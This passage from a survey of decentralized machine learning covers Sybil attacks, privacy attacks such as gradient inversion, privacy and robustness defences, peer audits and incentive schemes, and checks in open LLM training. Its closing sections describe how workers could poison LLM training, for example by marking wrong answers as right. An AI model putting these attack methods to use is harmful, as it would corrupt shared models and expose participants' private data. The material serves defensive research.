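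*LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on Elevator with 1,000 nodes and lists of 20 names. Attackers who each promoted only themselves won about one of the ten hub positions when they made up 5% of the nodes. Attackers who promoted one another won 1.34 positions with 1% of the nodes, began to take over at 2% (20 nodes, just enough to fill a list) and held all ten at 5%.

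The LIFT defence replaces the hubs after 100 cycles. Every honest node seeds the same random number generator with the current hubs' identifiers, so they all draw the same ten new hubs without exchanging further messages.

| Attackers | Hubs remaining at the end | Hostile hubs | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.58 | 0.34 | 4% |
| 10% | 7.82 | 3.19 | 41% |
| 15% | 6.71 | 4.21 | 63% |

The attackers lost nearly all their positions at the redraw, but at 10% and 15% they gradually regained many of them because nodes went back to counting names.

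A more careful attacker could also manipulate the draw, which the tests did not cover. At 5%, the 50 attackers hold all ten hub positions before the draw, so they may be able to choose which ten of them supply the input. There are about ten billion combinations, and roughly one in 480,000 would give them at least six of the ten new hubs. The abstract describes the generator as cryptographically secure, but the implementation uses Java's ordinary one. A secure generator would not prevent this search, because attackers can compute the result for any input just as honest nodes can.

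LIFT also requires each node to be able to find any other by its number, so it depends on the kind of complete directory that peer sampling is meant to make unnecessary.

### One attacker with many names

Even perfectly uniform sampling gives each name, rather than each participant, an equal chance of being chosen. In a Sybil attack, one participant registers many names. Suppose each of the ten attackers in the earlier example registers ten. The network then appears to have 190 nodes, 100 of them hostile. An honest node that draws 15 peers gets about eight hostile ones on average, and more than half of all samples lack an honest majority. A ranking function does not help, because every new name gets its own chance of a low score.

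The protocols described here mostly avoid this problem by assumption. Belal and colleagues exclude Sybil attacks. Legheraba and colleagues assume that the network assigns identifiers at random and that attackers cannot change them, which stops attackers from choosing favourable identifiers but not from joining repeatedly. El Mrini and colleagues take $n$ and $b$ as given. BASALT comes closest to addressing the problem, since it is meant for networks that anyone may join. It relies on increasing the resources an attacker needs to bias the samples, and its analysis considers attackers with the resources of a large institution or a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers).

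A certificate authority could limit each participant to one identity, but everyone would have to trust a central party again. The alternative is to make each identity costly, for example by requiring a deposit that the owner loses if other nodes catch them cheating.

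## Curious peers and the conflict between privacy and filtering

The filters described so far compare models, so each node needs to see its neighbours' full models. An honest-but-curious node can use those models to learn about other nodes' data. Hiding the models would prevent this but would also make them hard to filter.

### What a neighbour's model reveals

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) tested two kinds of attack in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular example, such as one patient's scan, was in a node's training data. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually good fit suggests that the example was in the training data. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training examples from a node's gradient.

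Membership inference is easier in a sparse network because information spreads slowly. If nodes in a line take plain averages, node 2's latest update enters node 1's model with a weight of one half. An update from node 5 arrives three rounds later with a weight of 1/54. Each node's model therefore reflects its own data and its neighbours' data far more than other nodes' data. Pasquini and colleagues compared a curious peer with a curious user in federated learning, who sees only the combined model. The peer identified training examples more accurately, but this advantage disappeared once the nodes' models converged.

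More links make the models similar sooner, which weakened membership inference when the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24 in a network of 36. But more links make gradient inversion easier. To isolate a victim's gradient, the attacker must know the model the victim started from, which it can compute exactly if it is connected to all of the victim's neighbours. Suppose the victim averaged the values 0, 3 and 6 in the last round, so it started this round at 3. If it now sends 2.6, its gradient step was −0.4. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's neighbours can try different subsets of the models it received until one implies a plausibly small step.

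For softmax regression trained on a single example, the gradient reveals the whole example. As shown earlier, the gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k-\mathbf{1}[b=k])\,a$, where $a$ is the image. The classifier normally also has a constant term for each class, whose gradient is just $p_k-\mathbf{1}[b=k]$. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $a$. For larger models, attackers search for images that would produce the observed gradient. Pasquini and colleagues did this with batches of 16 small photographs.

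They conclude that peer-to-peer learning never protects users better than federated learning. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its gradient inversion tests, reconstructed images got worse as the network got sparser, and only a fully connected network leaked about as much as federated learning without encryption. The results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. A peer with a few neighbours sees more than a federated user but less than an unprotected federated server, which receives every update.

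### Recovering the data of distant nodes

In the first section's ring, node 1 solved an equation to find the private number of node 3, even though the two were not connected. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* generalises this to any network whose mixing matrix the attacker knows. An attacker with $m$ neighbours collects $mT$ equations in $T$ rounds and can use standard elimination to find which private values those equations determine. This depends only on the mixing matrix, so an attacker or a careful designer can identify the exposed nodes before training starts.

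It is hard to predict by eye how many nodes an attacker can expose. In one of the paper's examples, two of four nodes are exposed, and adding a fifth exposes them all. In random networks and in a network of Facebook friends, the best predictor of the share of nodes the attacker could recover was its number of neighbours (correlation 0.94). Changing partners every round does not help if the attacker knows who met whom, and may expose more nodes because the attacker meets more of them directly.

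Gradient descent makes the problem harder because every round adds new gradients, and so new unknowns. The attack treats each node's gradient as nearly constant, which is reasonable late in training with a small learning rate. It finds the gradients that best fit all the messages and then inverts them. The test used a line of 31 nodes with one image each and the attacker at one end. With a softmax classifier, the attacker recovered informative versions of photographs up to 28 links away. With a small neural network and handwritten digits, the attack succeeded up to 26 links away.

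These conditions favour the attacker. If each link on the line has a weight of one third, a node 28 links away first appears in the messages the attacker receives with a weight of $1/3^{27}$, or about one in 7.6 trillion. Nodes often send numbers with only about seven significant digits, and rounding at that precision would probably hide such a distant node, though nearby nodes would still be exposed.

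### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a protocol's messages. A protocol is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if changing one participant's data raises the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small amount $\delta$. Some definitions protect a participant's whole dataset, while others protect one training example at a time.

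The usual way to protect privacy is to add random noise. A trusted party could compute the average and add a little noise to the result. Without one, each node must add enough noise to protect itself against someone who sees everything it sends. This is called local differential privacy. With $n$ nodes, the expected squared error of the average is then $n$ times as large for the same level of protection.

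Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022), in *Muffliato*, argue that this is too pessimistic because nobody in a peer-to-peer network sees every message. In their protocol, each node adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to its value once, and the nodes then run several rounds of gossip averaging. To describe how protection varies with position, they define pairwise network differential privacy. Let $O_v(D)$ be everything node $v$ sees when the nodes hold data $D$. For every pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, and all data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only at node $u$, the protocol must satisfy

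$$D_\alpha\big(O_v(D)\,\Vert\,O_v(D')\big)\le f(u,v).$$

Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart, and $\alpha>1$ sets how much weight it gives to rare outcomes. The limit $f(u,v)$ can differ for each pair of nodes, so a node can have stronger protection against strangers than against its neighbours.

For a fixed mixing matrix, Cyffers and colleagues give the formula

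$$f(u,v)=\frac{\alpha\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{w}\sum_{t}\frac{(W^t)_{uw}^2}{\lVert (W^t)_w\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one node's value can change. The sum covers every message that a neighbour $w$ sends to $v$ after $t$ rounds of averaging, and each term compares $u$'s squared weight in that message with the squared weights of all nodes. The factor in front is the local privacy loss, which is what someone would learn by seeing $u$'s noisy value directly.

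In a large ring where each node gives itself a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter, the privacy loss to a node two links away is, by the formula, 0.89 of the local loss after five messages from each neighbour. It falls to 0.11 at three links and 0.006 at four. By the same measure, the average loss over all pairs in a well-connected network comes close to what a trusted party could achieve.

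However, the formula adds up what each message reveals on its own, and a curious node can combine messages. Nodes add noise only once, so every message mixes the same noisy numbers. In the ring, node 1 first receives node 2's noisy number. Node 2's next message contains a quarter of node 1's noisy number, half of node 2's and a quarter of node 3's. Node 1 already knows the first two, so it can calculate node 3's exactly. Node 3 is then protected only by its own noise and suffers the full local privacy loss, while the formula gives a sixth of that loss after two messages. After five messages, node 1 knows the noisy numbers of all nodes up to five links away. Distance therefore adds no protection for a node whose noisy number can be calculated this way.

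Noise can also ruin training. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) tested Muffliato at three noise levels on a neural network trained on photographs divided unevenly among peers. The lowest level barely reduced the success of membership inference. At the middle level, training broke down after about 45 rounds, and at the highest it never converged.

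### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of several inputs without revealing the inputs. Suppose nodes A, B and C hold 4, 8 and 12. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 17 for B and C. In each pair, the first node adds the number to its input and the second subtracts it.

| Node | Input | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 +31 | 85 |
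| B | 8 | −50 +17 | −25 |
| C | 12 | −31 −17 | −36 |
| Sum | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The receiver learns that the average is 8, but it cannot infer anything about the sender's input from any single message. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that every possible message is equally likely.

Secure aggregation needs no noise and leaves the average exact, but in a sparse network it hides less than it seems to. A node that receives only the average of its neighbourhood learns as much as an attacker with one neighbour who sends that average in the clear. In the line of 31 nodes, the attacker had only one neighbour and still recovered data from distant nodes.

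Two colluding nodes can also learn another node's input despite the masks. If one receives the sum of the inputs from A, B and C (24) and the other receives the sum from A and B only (12), they can subtract to find C's input (12). Pasquini and colleagues point out that stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this, because both sums are legitimate outputs. They found that peer-to-peer learning could match the privacy of federated learning against passive users only with secure aggregation in a fully connected network, where every node has as much traffic as a server.

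### Sending models in pieces

Biswas and colleagues avoid both noise and masks. In their system, Shatter, each machine runs several virtual nodes, which are separate processes that communicate on its behalf. The machine divides its model's parameters at random into equal chunks and gives one chunk to each virtual node. The virtual nodes exchange chunks with randomly chosen partners, which change every round, and pass what they receive to their machine. For each parameter, the machine averages its own value with all the values it received. Nobody else knows which virtual nodes belong to the same machine.

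Suppose 100 machines each have eight random partners. In ordinary learning, a curious machine receives a given machine's whole model in about 8% of rounds. If every machine instead runs 16 virtual nodes with eight partners each, the curious machine still receives nearly 8% of that machine's parameters per round on average. But the chance of receiving the whole model in one round is below one in $10^{17}$, and the chunks are not labeled with the sender's name.

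Privacy also depends on which parameters nodes share. Gradient inversion still produced recognisable images when nodes shared only the eighth of their parameters with the largest gradients, but it produced only blurs when they shared a random eighth. Biswas and colleagues report that using 16 virtual nodes per machine made it infeasible to invert gradients, infer membership or link chunks to the data behind them. They assume that all machines follow the protocol and do not collude.

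### How these defences obstruct filters

Adding noise for privacy increases the distance between honest models. Suppose two honest nodes have identical models with a million parameters, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every parameter. The Euclidean distance between their models is now about 71. A filter that accepts both must also accept a false model that an attacker has moved a similar distance, so attacks such as "A little is enough" can make larger changes without being filtered out.

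Masks hide the inputs that a filter would compare. If node C enters 490 instead of 12, its message changes from −36 to 442, but because the masks are random, either message could come from an honest node. The receiver sees only that the average is now 167. It can reject the whole sum, but it can't tell which node to exclude.

A node that receives models in chunks cannot compare whole models. A rule that treats each parameter separately, such as the trimmed mean, could still work, but each chunk comes from a different group of peers, and any of these groups may contain too many attackers. In the earlier example, with ten attackers among 100 nodes and 15 peers per draw, the chance that some honest node lost its honest majority during training was 2.6%. With a separate draw for each of 16 chunks, the chance that this happens for at least one chunk rises to about 34%, although only a sixteenth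 of the model would be at risk each time.

Shatter hides by design which machine runs each virtual node, and this creates a larger problem. Ten Byzantine machines with 16 virtual nodes each could have all 160 send the same chunk. Each of the 90 honest machines sends that chunk from only one virtual node, so 64% of the chunk's senders would be Byzantine. Receivers could not tell that the 160 belong to ten machines.

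Filters can weaken privacy in turn. Clipping reduces what a node learns from its neighbours, so its model stays closer to its own data and reveals more about that data. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this with an echo attack, in which a Byzantine node estimates what the victim's data contributed to its model and sends the estimate back, causing the model to overfit. In a network of 36 nodes, the gap between the victim's accuracy on training data and on new data was about ten times that of other nodes. Clipping tended to make the leak worse because it also limited the influence of honest models, which would have diluted the echo.

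### How noise and filtering combine

Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, analysed nodes that add Gaussian noise to their models and filter what they receive. They measure a filter by two numbers. The first, written here as $\phi$, limits how far its output can be from a weighted average of the honest models, relative to the distance of the farthest honest model from that average. The second, $\chi^2$, measures how unequal the honest nodes' influence is, and is zero when they all count the same. For strongly convex costs, the remaining error and the privacy loss are of order

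$$(\phi^2+\chi^2)(M^2+C^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{M^2K}{C^2}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible length of a gradient, $K$ is the number of rounds, and $C$ is the noise level. Each node's noise is $C$ times the step size. Doubling $C$ cuts the privacy loss to a quarter but quadruples the noise's contribution to the error. The full bound also multiplies that contribution by the number of parameters.

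Without Byzantine nodes, $\phi$ and $\chi$ can both be zero, and the effect of the noise disappears over time because the step size shrinks. With a filter, some of the effect remains, so the amount of privacy noise a network can tolerate depends on the filter. In a fully connected network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, the paper's formulas give $\phi^2=0.04$ for IOS, 1.6 for the trimmed mean and 2.2 for clipping with its oracle threshold. The figures for IOS and the trimmed mean assume that the filter removes every false message.

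These figures rank the filters but do not guarantee that any of them works here. The proof requires $\phi$ to be below a threshold of at most $1/(8\sqrt{h})$, which is 0.04 for ten honest nodes, but IOS has a $\phi$ of 0.2. Even in a fully connected network, IOS would need at least 65 honest nodes to meet this condition with one Byzantine node.

The experiments fit the ranking. Ye and colleagues trained a softmax classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest nodes, each holding images of a single digit, and two Byzantine nodes. Each pair of nodes had a 70% chance of being connected. The noise gave $\varepsilon=1.67$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$ over the whole run, so changing one training example could raise the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of about five.

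Noise made little difference when the Byzantine nodes were removed. In the strongest attack, Byzantine nodes sent the honest nodes' average multiplied by −10. Against this attack, the trimmed mean and clipping were unstable without noise and failed with noise, while IOS performed well in both cases. The researchers tuned each filter for the best result, which a real network could not do without knowing which nodes were honest.

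### Brave: comparing values under a shared mask

Other protocols use cryptography to filter models while keeping them hidden. *Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies a trimmed mean in a fully connected network where any node may be curious and up to $F$ may be Byzantine. It requires $n>3F+2$, so ten nodes can tolerate two Byzantine ones.

Each node first publishes a commitment $g^{w}h^{r}$ to every parameter $w$ of its model, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is random and secret. The commitment reveals nothing about $w$, but the node cannot later claim a different value. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so others can check a sum without seeing its parts.

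The nodes then compare their values in pairs. Suppose P holds 4 and chooses the mask 50, while Q holds 9 and chooses the mask 30:

1. P sends Q its masked value, 54, and Q sends P its masked value, 39.
2. P adds its own mask to Q's message and sends the result, 89, to everyone except Q.
3. Q adds its own mask to P's message and sends the result, 84, to everyone except P.

Both results contain the same total mask of 80, so the other nodes can see that P's value is smaller. They check the numbers against the commitments and broadcast the order. Once all nodes agree on the order, they drop the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values of each parameter. The remaining nodes add masks that cancel, and everyone computes the sum. If the sum does not match the commitments, the nodes can identify who cheated.

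Xu and colleagues prove that each masked value on its own reveals nothing about the model if curious nodes do not collude. But a single node can combine the masked values it receives. A third node that sees 84 and 89 learns that the two underlying values differ by exactly 5, and it learns such differences for every pair of other nodes. It can then use the published sum to recover the values themselves.

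Suppose six nodes tolerate one Byzantine node, and a curious node holds 5. From the differences, it knows that the other five hold $a$, $a+2$, $a+5$, $a+7$ and $a+10$ for some unknown $a$. The filter drops $a$ and $a+10$, and the remaining four values add up to 25. The curious node solves $5+(a+2)+(a+5)+(a+7)=25$ to get $a=2$, which gives it everyone's value. Repeating this for each parameter gives it every other node's complete model.

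As a filter, Brave worked well. Ten nodes with similar data, two of them Byzantine, trained a small network on handwritten digits:

| Behaviour of the Byzantine nodes | Averaging | Brave |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97.35% | 97.21% |
| Flip their labels | 89.91% | 96.74% |
| Reverse the sign of their models | 11.35% | 97.02% |
| Add strong noise to their models | 53.01% | 97.12% |

Xu and colleagues did not measure traffic or running time. In step 2 or 3, each of ten nodes sends a result about each of its nine peers to the other eight. This makes 720 messages per round of learning, each with four numbers per parameter, and the number of messages grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Ordinary training with ten nodes takes 90 messages, each with one number per parameter.

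### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Giskard, the protocol of Touat and colleagues, finds the median of each parameter without comparing any two nodes' values. It counts how many nodes hold a value no greater than a public number, the pivot. If a majority do, the median is at or below the pivot, and otherwise it is above. Each count halves the remaining range.

Suppose four honest nodes hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, a fifth is Byzantine, and the search for the median starts between −8 and 8. No honest value is at or below 0, so the median is above 0. All four are at or below 4, so the median is at most 4. At a pivot of 2, two honest values are at or below the pivot, so the Byzantine node's answer decides which way the search goes and whether the result ends up close to 2 or 3. The Byzantine node can change each count by at most one, however extreme the value it claims to hold.

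To keep the answers secret, each node splits its answer, a 1 or a 0, among the members of a small committee. A node with the answer 1 might choose the random line $1+5x$ and give the members its values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 6, 11 and 16. One share reveals nothing, but any two determine the line and therefore the answer, which is its value at zero. If another node shares the answer 0 as $3x$, the members add their shares and get 9, 17 and 25. These lie on $1+8x$, whose value at zero is the total, 1. Giskard uses higher-degree curves, so a small number of colluding members cannot recover an answer, and does the arithmetic modulo a prime.

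A Byzantine node might share 1,000 instead of a 0 or a 1. The committee computes $b(1-b)$ from the shares of each answer $b$ and reveals only the result, which is zero exactly when $b$ is 0 or 1. It replaces any invalid answer with 0. Checking that the node trained its model honestly would take other methods, such as recomputing its gradient on shared data.

Committees re-share their totals as they pass them up a tree. The top committee adds random noise to the overall count, reveals the noisy result and sends the next pivot back down. Nodes learn only the noisy counts and the final median. Fewer than a quarter of each committee's members can be corrupted, so Giskard tolerates Byzantine nodes only up to a quarter of the network.

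Adding noise to the total rather than to each model protects privacy with less loss of accuracy, but it requires many nodes. The standard deviation of the noise in each count is $\sqrt{K/(2\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the privacy budget and $K$ is now the total number of counts during training. For one round of learning with 1,000 parameters and ten search steps each, $K$ is 10,000. With $\rho=1$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx 7.8$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard deviation is about 71. Noise of that size would overwhelm a count over 100 nodes but matters much less in a count over 10,000.

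Touat and colleagues simulated the learning side with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them Byzantine, on images of handwritten characters. Giskard was more accurate than filters applied to locally noised models in 11 of 12 settings. When the attackers reversed signs, Giskard's accuracy was about 91% at $\varepsilon=10$, about 56 percentage points higher than that of the filters. Even $\varepsilon=10$ is a loose privacy guarantee, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to about 22,000.

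The need for secrecy also limits the choice of filter. Touat and colleagues compared Giskard's median with CAF, a filter based on how models vary together, on 100 nodes, 25 of them Byzantine. On handwritten digits with very uneven data, the median fell to 18% accuracy under one attack while CAF kept 97%. But CAF needs repeated calculations that are impractical on secret shares. With moderately uneven data, the median reached at least 93%.

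The traffic is far beyond what most networks could carry. With 10% Byzantine nodes, Touat and colleagues calculated that the busiest node would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of one million. Giskard spreads the work better than a single committee would. At one million nodes and 1% Byzantine, the committee's members would have to handle 722 times as much traffic. But these figures are for computing the median of a single parameter, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In one round of learning with a million-parameter model among 1,000 nodes, the busiest node would send and receive 392 million GB, which would take about 99 years at one gigabit per second.

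## Checking peers' work and removing cheaters

A filter limits what a cheater can do in one round, but the cheater stays in the network and can try again in the next. An alternative is to recompute some of each peer's work and expel any peer whose results are false. The checker compares an update with what that peer should have computed, so an honest update passes even if it is unusual.

Recomputation works only if two honest machines get the same result from the same work. Graphics processors often add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. With about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the machine adds the 1 before subtracting, and to 1 if it adds the 1 last. *Verde* (2025) describes a procedure for settling disputes between servers that run the same training program. The procedure needs a library of operations that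 give identical results on different hardware. Running everything on two or more servers at least doubles the computation, and the total overhead is less than tenfold.

Checkers also need to see the data, which rules out most uses where nodes train on private records. Expulsion punishes a peer only if a new identity is hard to get, since otherwise the banned peer can return under another name.

### How peers audit one another

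Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed an auditing protocol for volunteers who train a large model on public data. With 16 peers, one round works like this:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on examples that a public random seed selects from the shared dataset.
2. It cuts the gradient into 16 parts and broadcasts a hash of each part, a short digest that commits it to those exact numbers.
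3. It sends part 1 to peer 1, part 2 to peer 2 and so on. Each peer combines the 16 versions of its own part using centred clipping, commits to the result and sends it to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number that no one can predict or control. It determines which peers will act as validators and whom they will check.
5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.

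Because of the split, each peer sends less than two gradients' worth of data per round, compared with 15 if it sent its whole gradient to every other peer. The hashes and checks add a small amount of traffic that does not grow with model size.

If a validator finds a mismatch, it accuses the peer it checked, and all the other peers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false. Some faults, such as a peer failing to send its part, leave no evidence. A peer that encounters such a fault can have the other peer removed, but must leave too. Byzantine peers cannot gain a majority this way. If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine and one of them uses the rule against an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are Byzantine, and their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

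Peers must also check step 3, because a single peer combines each part. Centred clipping finds the point where the clipped differences add up to zero. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 490 and a threshold of 2, that point is 3, because the clipped differences are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a Byzantine peer reports 3.5 instead, the clipped differences are −2, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Other peers can tell that the result is wrong because these add up to −1.5.

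In a real model, each difference is a long list of numbers, so each sender publishes only one number, which measures how far its difference points in a random direction. The peers pick this direction after the combining peer has committed to its result, so that peer cannot choose an error that the test would miss. Accomplices could publish false numbers to make the total zero, but the validators check those numbers too.

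### What the audits assume and achieve

Gorbunov and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine, that all peers can reach each other and that they sign their broadcasts. They also assume that all peers draw examples from the same dataset. This removes heterogeneity, so $G$ is zero and the unavoidable error of order $(b/n)G^2$ disappears. Sharing the dataset also lets a validator catch a peer that flips its labels, because the validator has the original labels, but it cannot detect labels that were already false in the dataset.

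For non-convex losses, they prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient's length down to $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^4}+\frac{n^2\delta\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants that describe the loss function. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the gradients, $\delta$ is the share of Byzantine peers and $m$ is the number of validators per round. Only the last term comes from the attackers. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four but multiplies the ordinary noise term by 16, so attackers add almost nothing to a sufficiently long run. The reason is that every attack risks a ban, which limits the expected number of attacks. With centred clipping on a trusted server and no bans, the attackers' term also grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

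In the experiments, 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. If one validator and the peer it checks were drawn uniformly at each step, an honest validator would check one of the seven attackers in 9/16 · 7/15, or about 26%, of steps. This chance would fall to 10% with one attacker left, and removing all seven would take about 37 steps on average. In practice, the peers had usually banned every attacker within 150 steps.

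The filter has to limit the damage until cheaters are removed. Strong clipping with one validator protected training from every attack tested except "A little is enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the network's computing power. Centred clipping and two kinds of median, all run on a trusted server without audits, failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

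The protocol also worked for the language model ALBERT-large, again with seven attackers among 16 machines. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining it to the same point would have taken. The tests on this model did not include "A little is enough", the hardest attack to stop in the first experiment.

Gorbunov and colleagues let new peers join during training, but require each one to compute correct gradients over many consecutive rounds before the other peers use any of its gradients. A Sybil attacker must therefore do this computation for every identity, so its influence depends on its hardware rather than on how many identities it registers. They present this rule as a heuristic for attackers with limited computing power.

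### When cheating does not pay

A rational node may behave honestly just because an audit is possible. Aiyer and colleagues designed their backup service with the aim that every rational node would do best by following the protocol. If a node signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, anyone can compare the two messages to prove that it misbehaved. A node that doesn't reply leaves no such proof, so nodes refuse service to peers that fail to send an expected message, and they impose extra work on peers that reply late. A trusted authority controls who may join and can link each identity to a real person or organisation, so misbehaviour has lasting consequences.

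The same reasoning gives a simple condition for audits. Suppose a node gains $g$, compared with honest work, if it cheats and gets away with it. An audit catches it with probability $p$, and it then loses $S$. Its expected gain from cheating is

$$(1-p)\,g-pS,$$

so cheating does not pay when

$$pS>(1-p)\,g.$$

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) derives a condition of this form for a central "boss" who hires strangers to run calculations. The fine must be at least $(1-p)/p$ times the payment.

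For example, suppose a job pays 10 and costs 6 in electricity, and the boss audits 5% of jobs. A node that returns an invented result saves 6, so $g=6$. If an audit catches the node, it loses the honest profit of 4 and pays a fine $f$, so $S=f+4$. The condition becomes $0.05(f+4) > 0.95 \cdot 6$, so the fine must exceed 110. The rule of Belenkiy and colleagues gives 190. Their rule is stricter because it treats the whole payment as the gain, since the boss does not know what the work costs each node.

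| Share of jobs audited | Fine needed if the cost of 6 is known | Fine needed if the cost is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 590 | 990 |
| 5% | 110 | 190 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 |

If audits are rare, fines must be large, and nodes must be able to pay them. In the system proposed by Belenkiy and colleagues, only nodes with enough credit to cover the fine receive jobs, which can exclude honest participants with little money.

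Cheating is harder to deter when nodes can guess answers. If a lazy node can guess the right answer nine times out of ten, auditing 5% of jobs exposes it only 0.5% of the time, and the fine must be 199 times the payment. Belenkiy and colleagues prevent this guessing by requiring a hash of all the intermediate steps, which a node can't produce without doing the work.

A node might also skip only part of a long training job. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) divides the job into stages and checks a few at random. If a node skips a share $s$ of the stages, and each check of a skipped stage exposes it with probability $\kappa$, it passes all $k$ checks with probability about $(1-\kappa s)^k$. With ten checks that always catch a skipped stage ($\kappa = 1$), a node that skips a tenth of the work passes 35% of the time. In the example, it saves 0.6 in electricity but loses 6.5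 of its payment on average, so no fine is needed to deter it. *SEDULity* (2025) uses a similar calculation but adds a penalty taken from a security deposit. In one of its versions, $\kappa$ is one half, and the same node would pass 60% of the time.

Audits and fines don't stop an attacker who is willing to lose money. With 5% audits, a node that always sends false results gets 19 of them accepted, on average, before the first audit catches it. At 10 each, it earns 190, which exactly covers the fine of 190. The attack costs it only the profit it would have made honestly and whatever it spends producing the false results. A fine of 1,000 would leave it with a net loss of 810, which a competitor might still be willing to pay to get those 19 results accepted.

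The designer may also misjudge what participants want. SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life, rewarded its users only with points on a public leaderboard. Belenkiy and colleagues describe a modified version of the SETI@home software that did no calculations and returned bogus results.

### Open language-model training

Recent projects have let strangers help train language models over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) presents Gauntlet, the incentive scheme that Templar used for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the use of Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. *SENTINEL*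 (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks for models too large for any single peer to hold.

| | INTELLECT-2 | Gauntlet | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the checks | Text that workers generate | Effect of each update on the loss | Signals between layers of the model |
| Checkers | Trusted validators | Validators with money at stake | Trusted verifier nodes |
| Main adversary | Workers that cut corners | Peers that seek undeserved rewards, with some protection against Byzantine ones | Hostile workers, fewer than half at each stage |
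| Remaining trusted parties | Training cluster, validators, relay servers, coordinator | Validator with the largest stake | Verifiers, workers on the first and last layers |
| Misbehaviour reported | No count of cheaters | Low-quality updates and suspected copying | Simulated attacks only |
| Evidence | Live run and tests | Live runs and simulations | Convergence proof and experiments |

### INTELLECT-2: checking generated text

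INTELLECT-2 was trained by reinforcement learning. Workers used the current model to answer mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on their answers. A worker could save money by running a smaller or lower-precision model, so validators needed to know which model had produced each answer.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a worker's output that is designed to tolerate small differences between machines. For every 32 tokens (words or parts of words), the worker records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the numbers. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator processes all the tokens at once.

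The validator rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in scale, or if their digits differ too much. In tests on different hardware and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches, while runs in which the worker had secretly added an instruction to the prompt had at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes to a prompt or model are harder to detect.

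TOPLOC alone also misses a worker that generates the text with a model that needs less compute, then runs the text through the correct model to obtain a valid proof. To catch this, INTELLECT-2's validators look for an unusual number of tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability. They also check that the worker answered the problems assigned to it, since it might otherwise choose easy ones. The system penalises and expels a worker whose submission fails.

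These checks are suited to catching workers that want to save money. Workers also report whether each answer was right, but the validators only check that these reported values fall within set bounds. None of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe recomputes them. A Byzantine worker could apparently run the correct model, mark wrong answers as right and still pass the checks, which would be a form of label poisoning.

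### Gauntlet: paying for useful updates

In Gauntlet, a validator measures the model's loss on a sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of a peer's update, and measures the loss again. The more the loss falls, the higher the peer's rating and earnings. Peers' work does not have to be reproducible, so they may use extra data or better settings, which a check by exact recomputation would flag as cheating.

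To prevent peers from copying each other's updates, the validator assigns each peer its own data and tests whether the peer's update improves the model more on that data than on a random sample. An honestly trained update should pass more often than not, while a copied one should pass only about half the time, so the copier's score tends toward zero. Rewards grow with the square of the score, which discourages peers from splitting their hardware among several identities. If scores start from zero, one peer with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten peers with a score of 1 combined.

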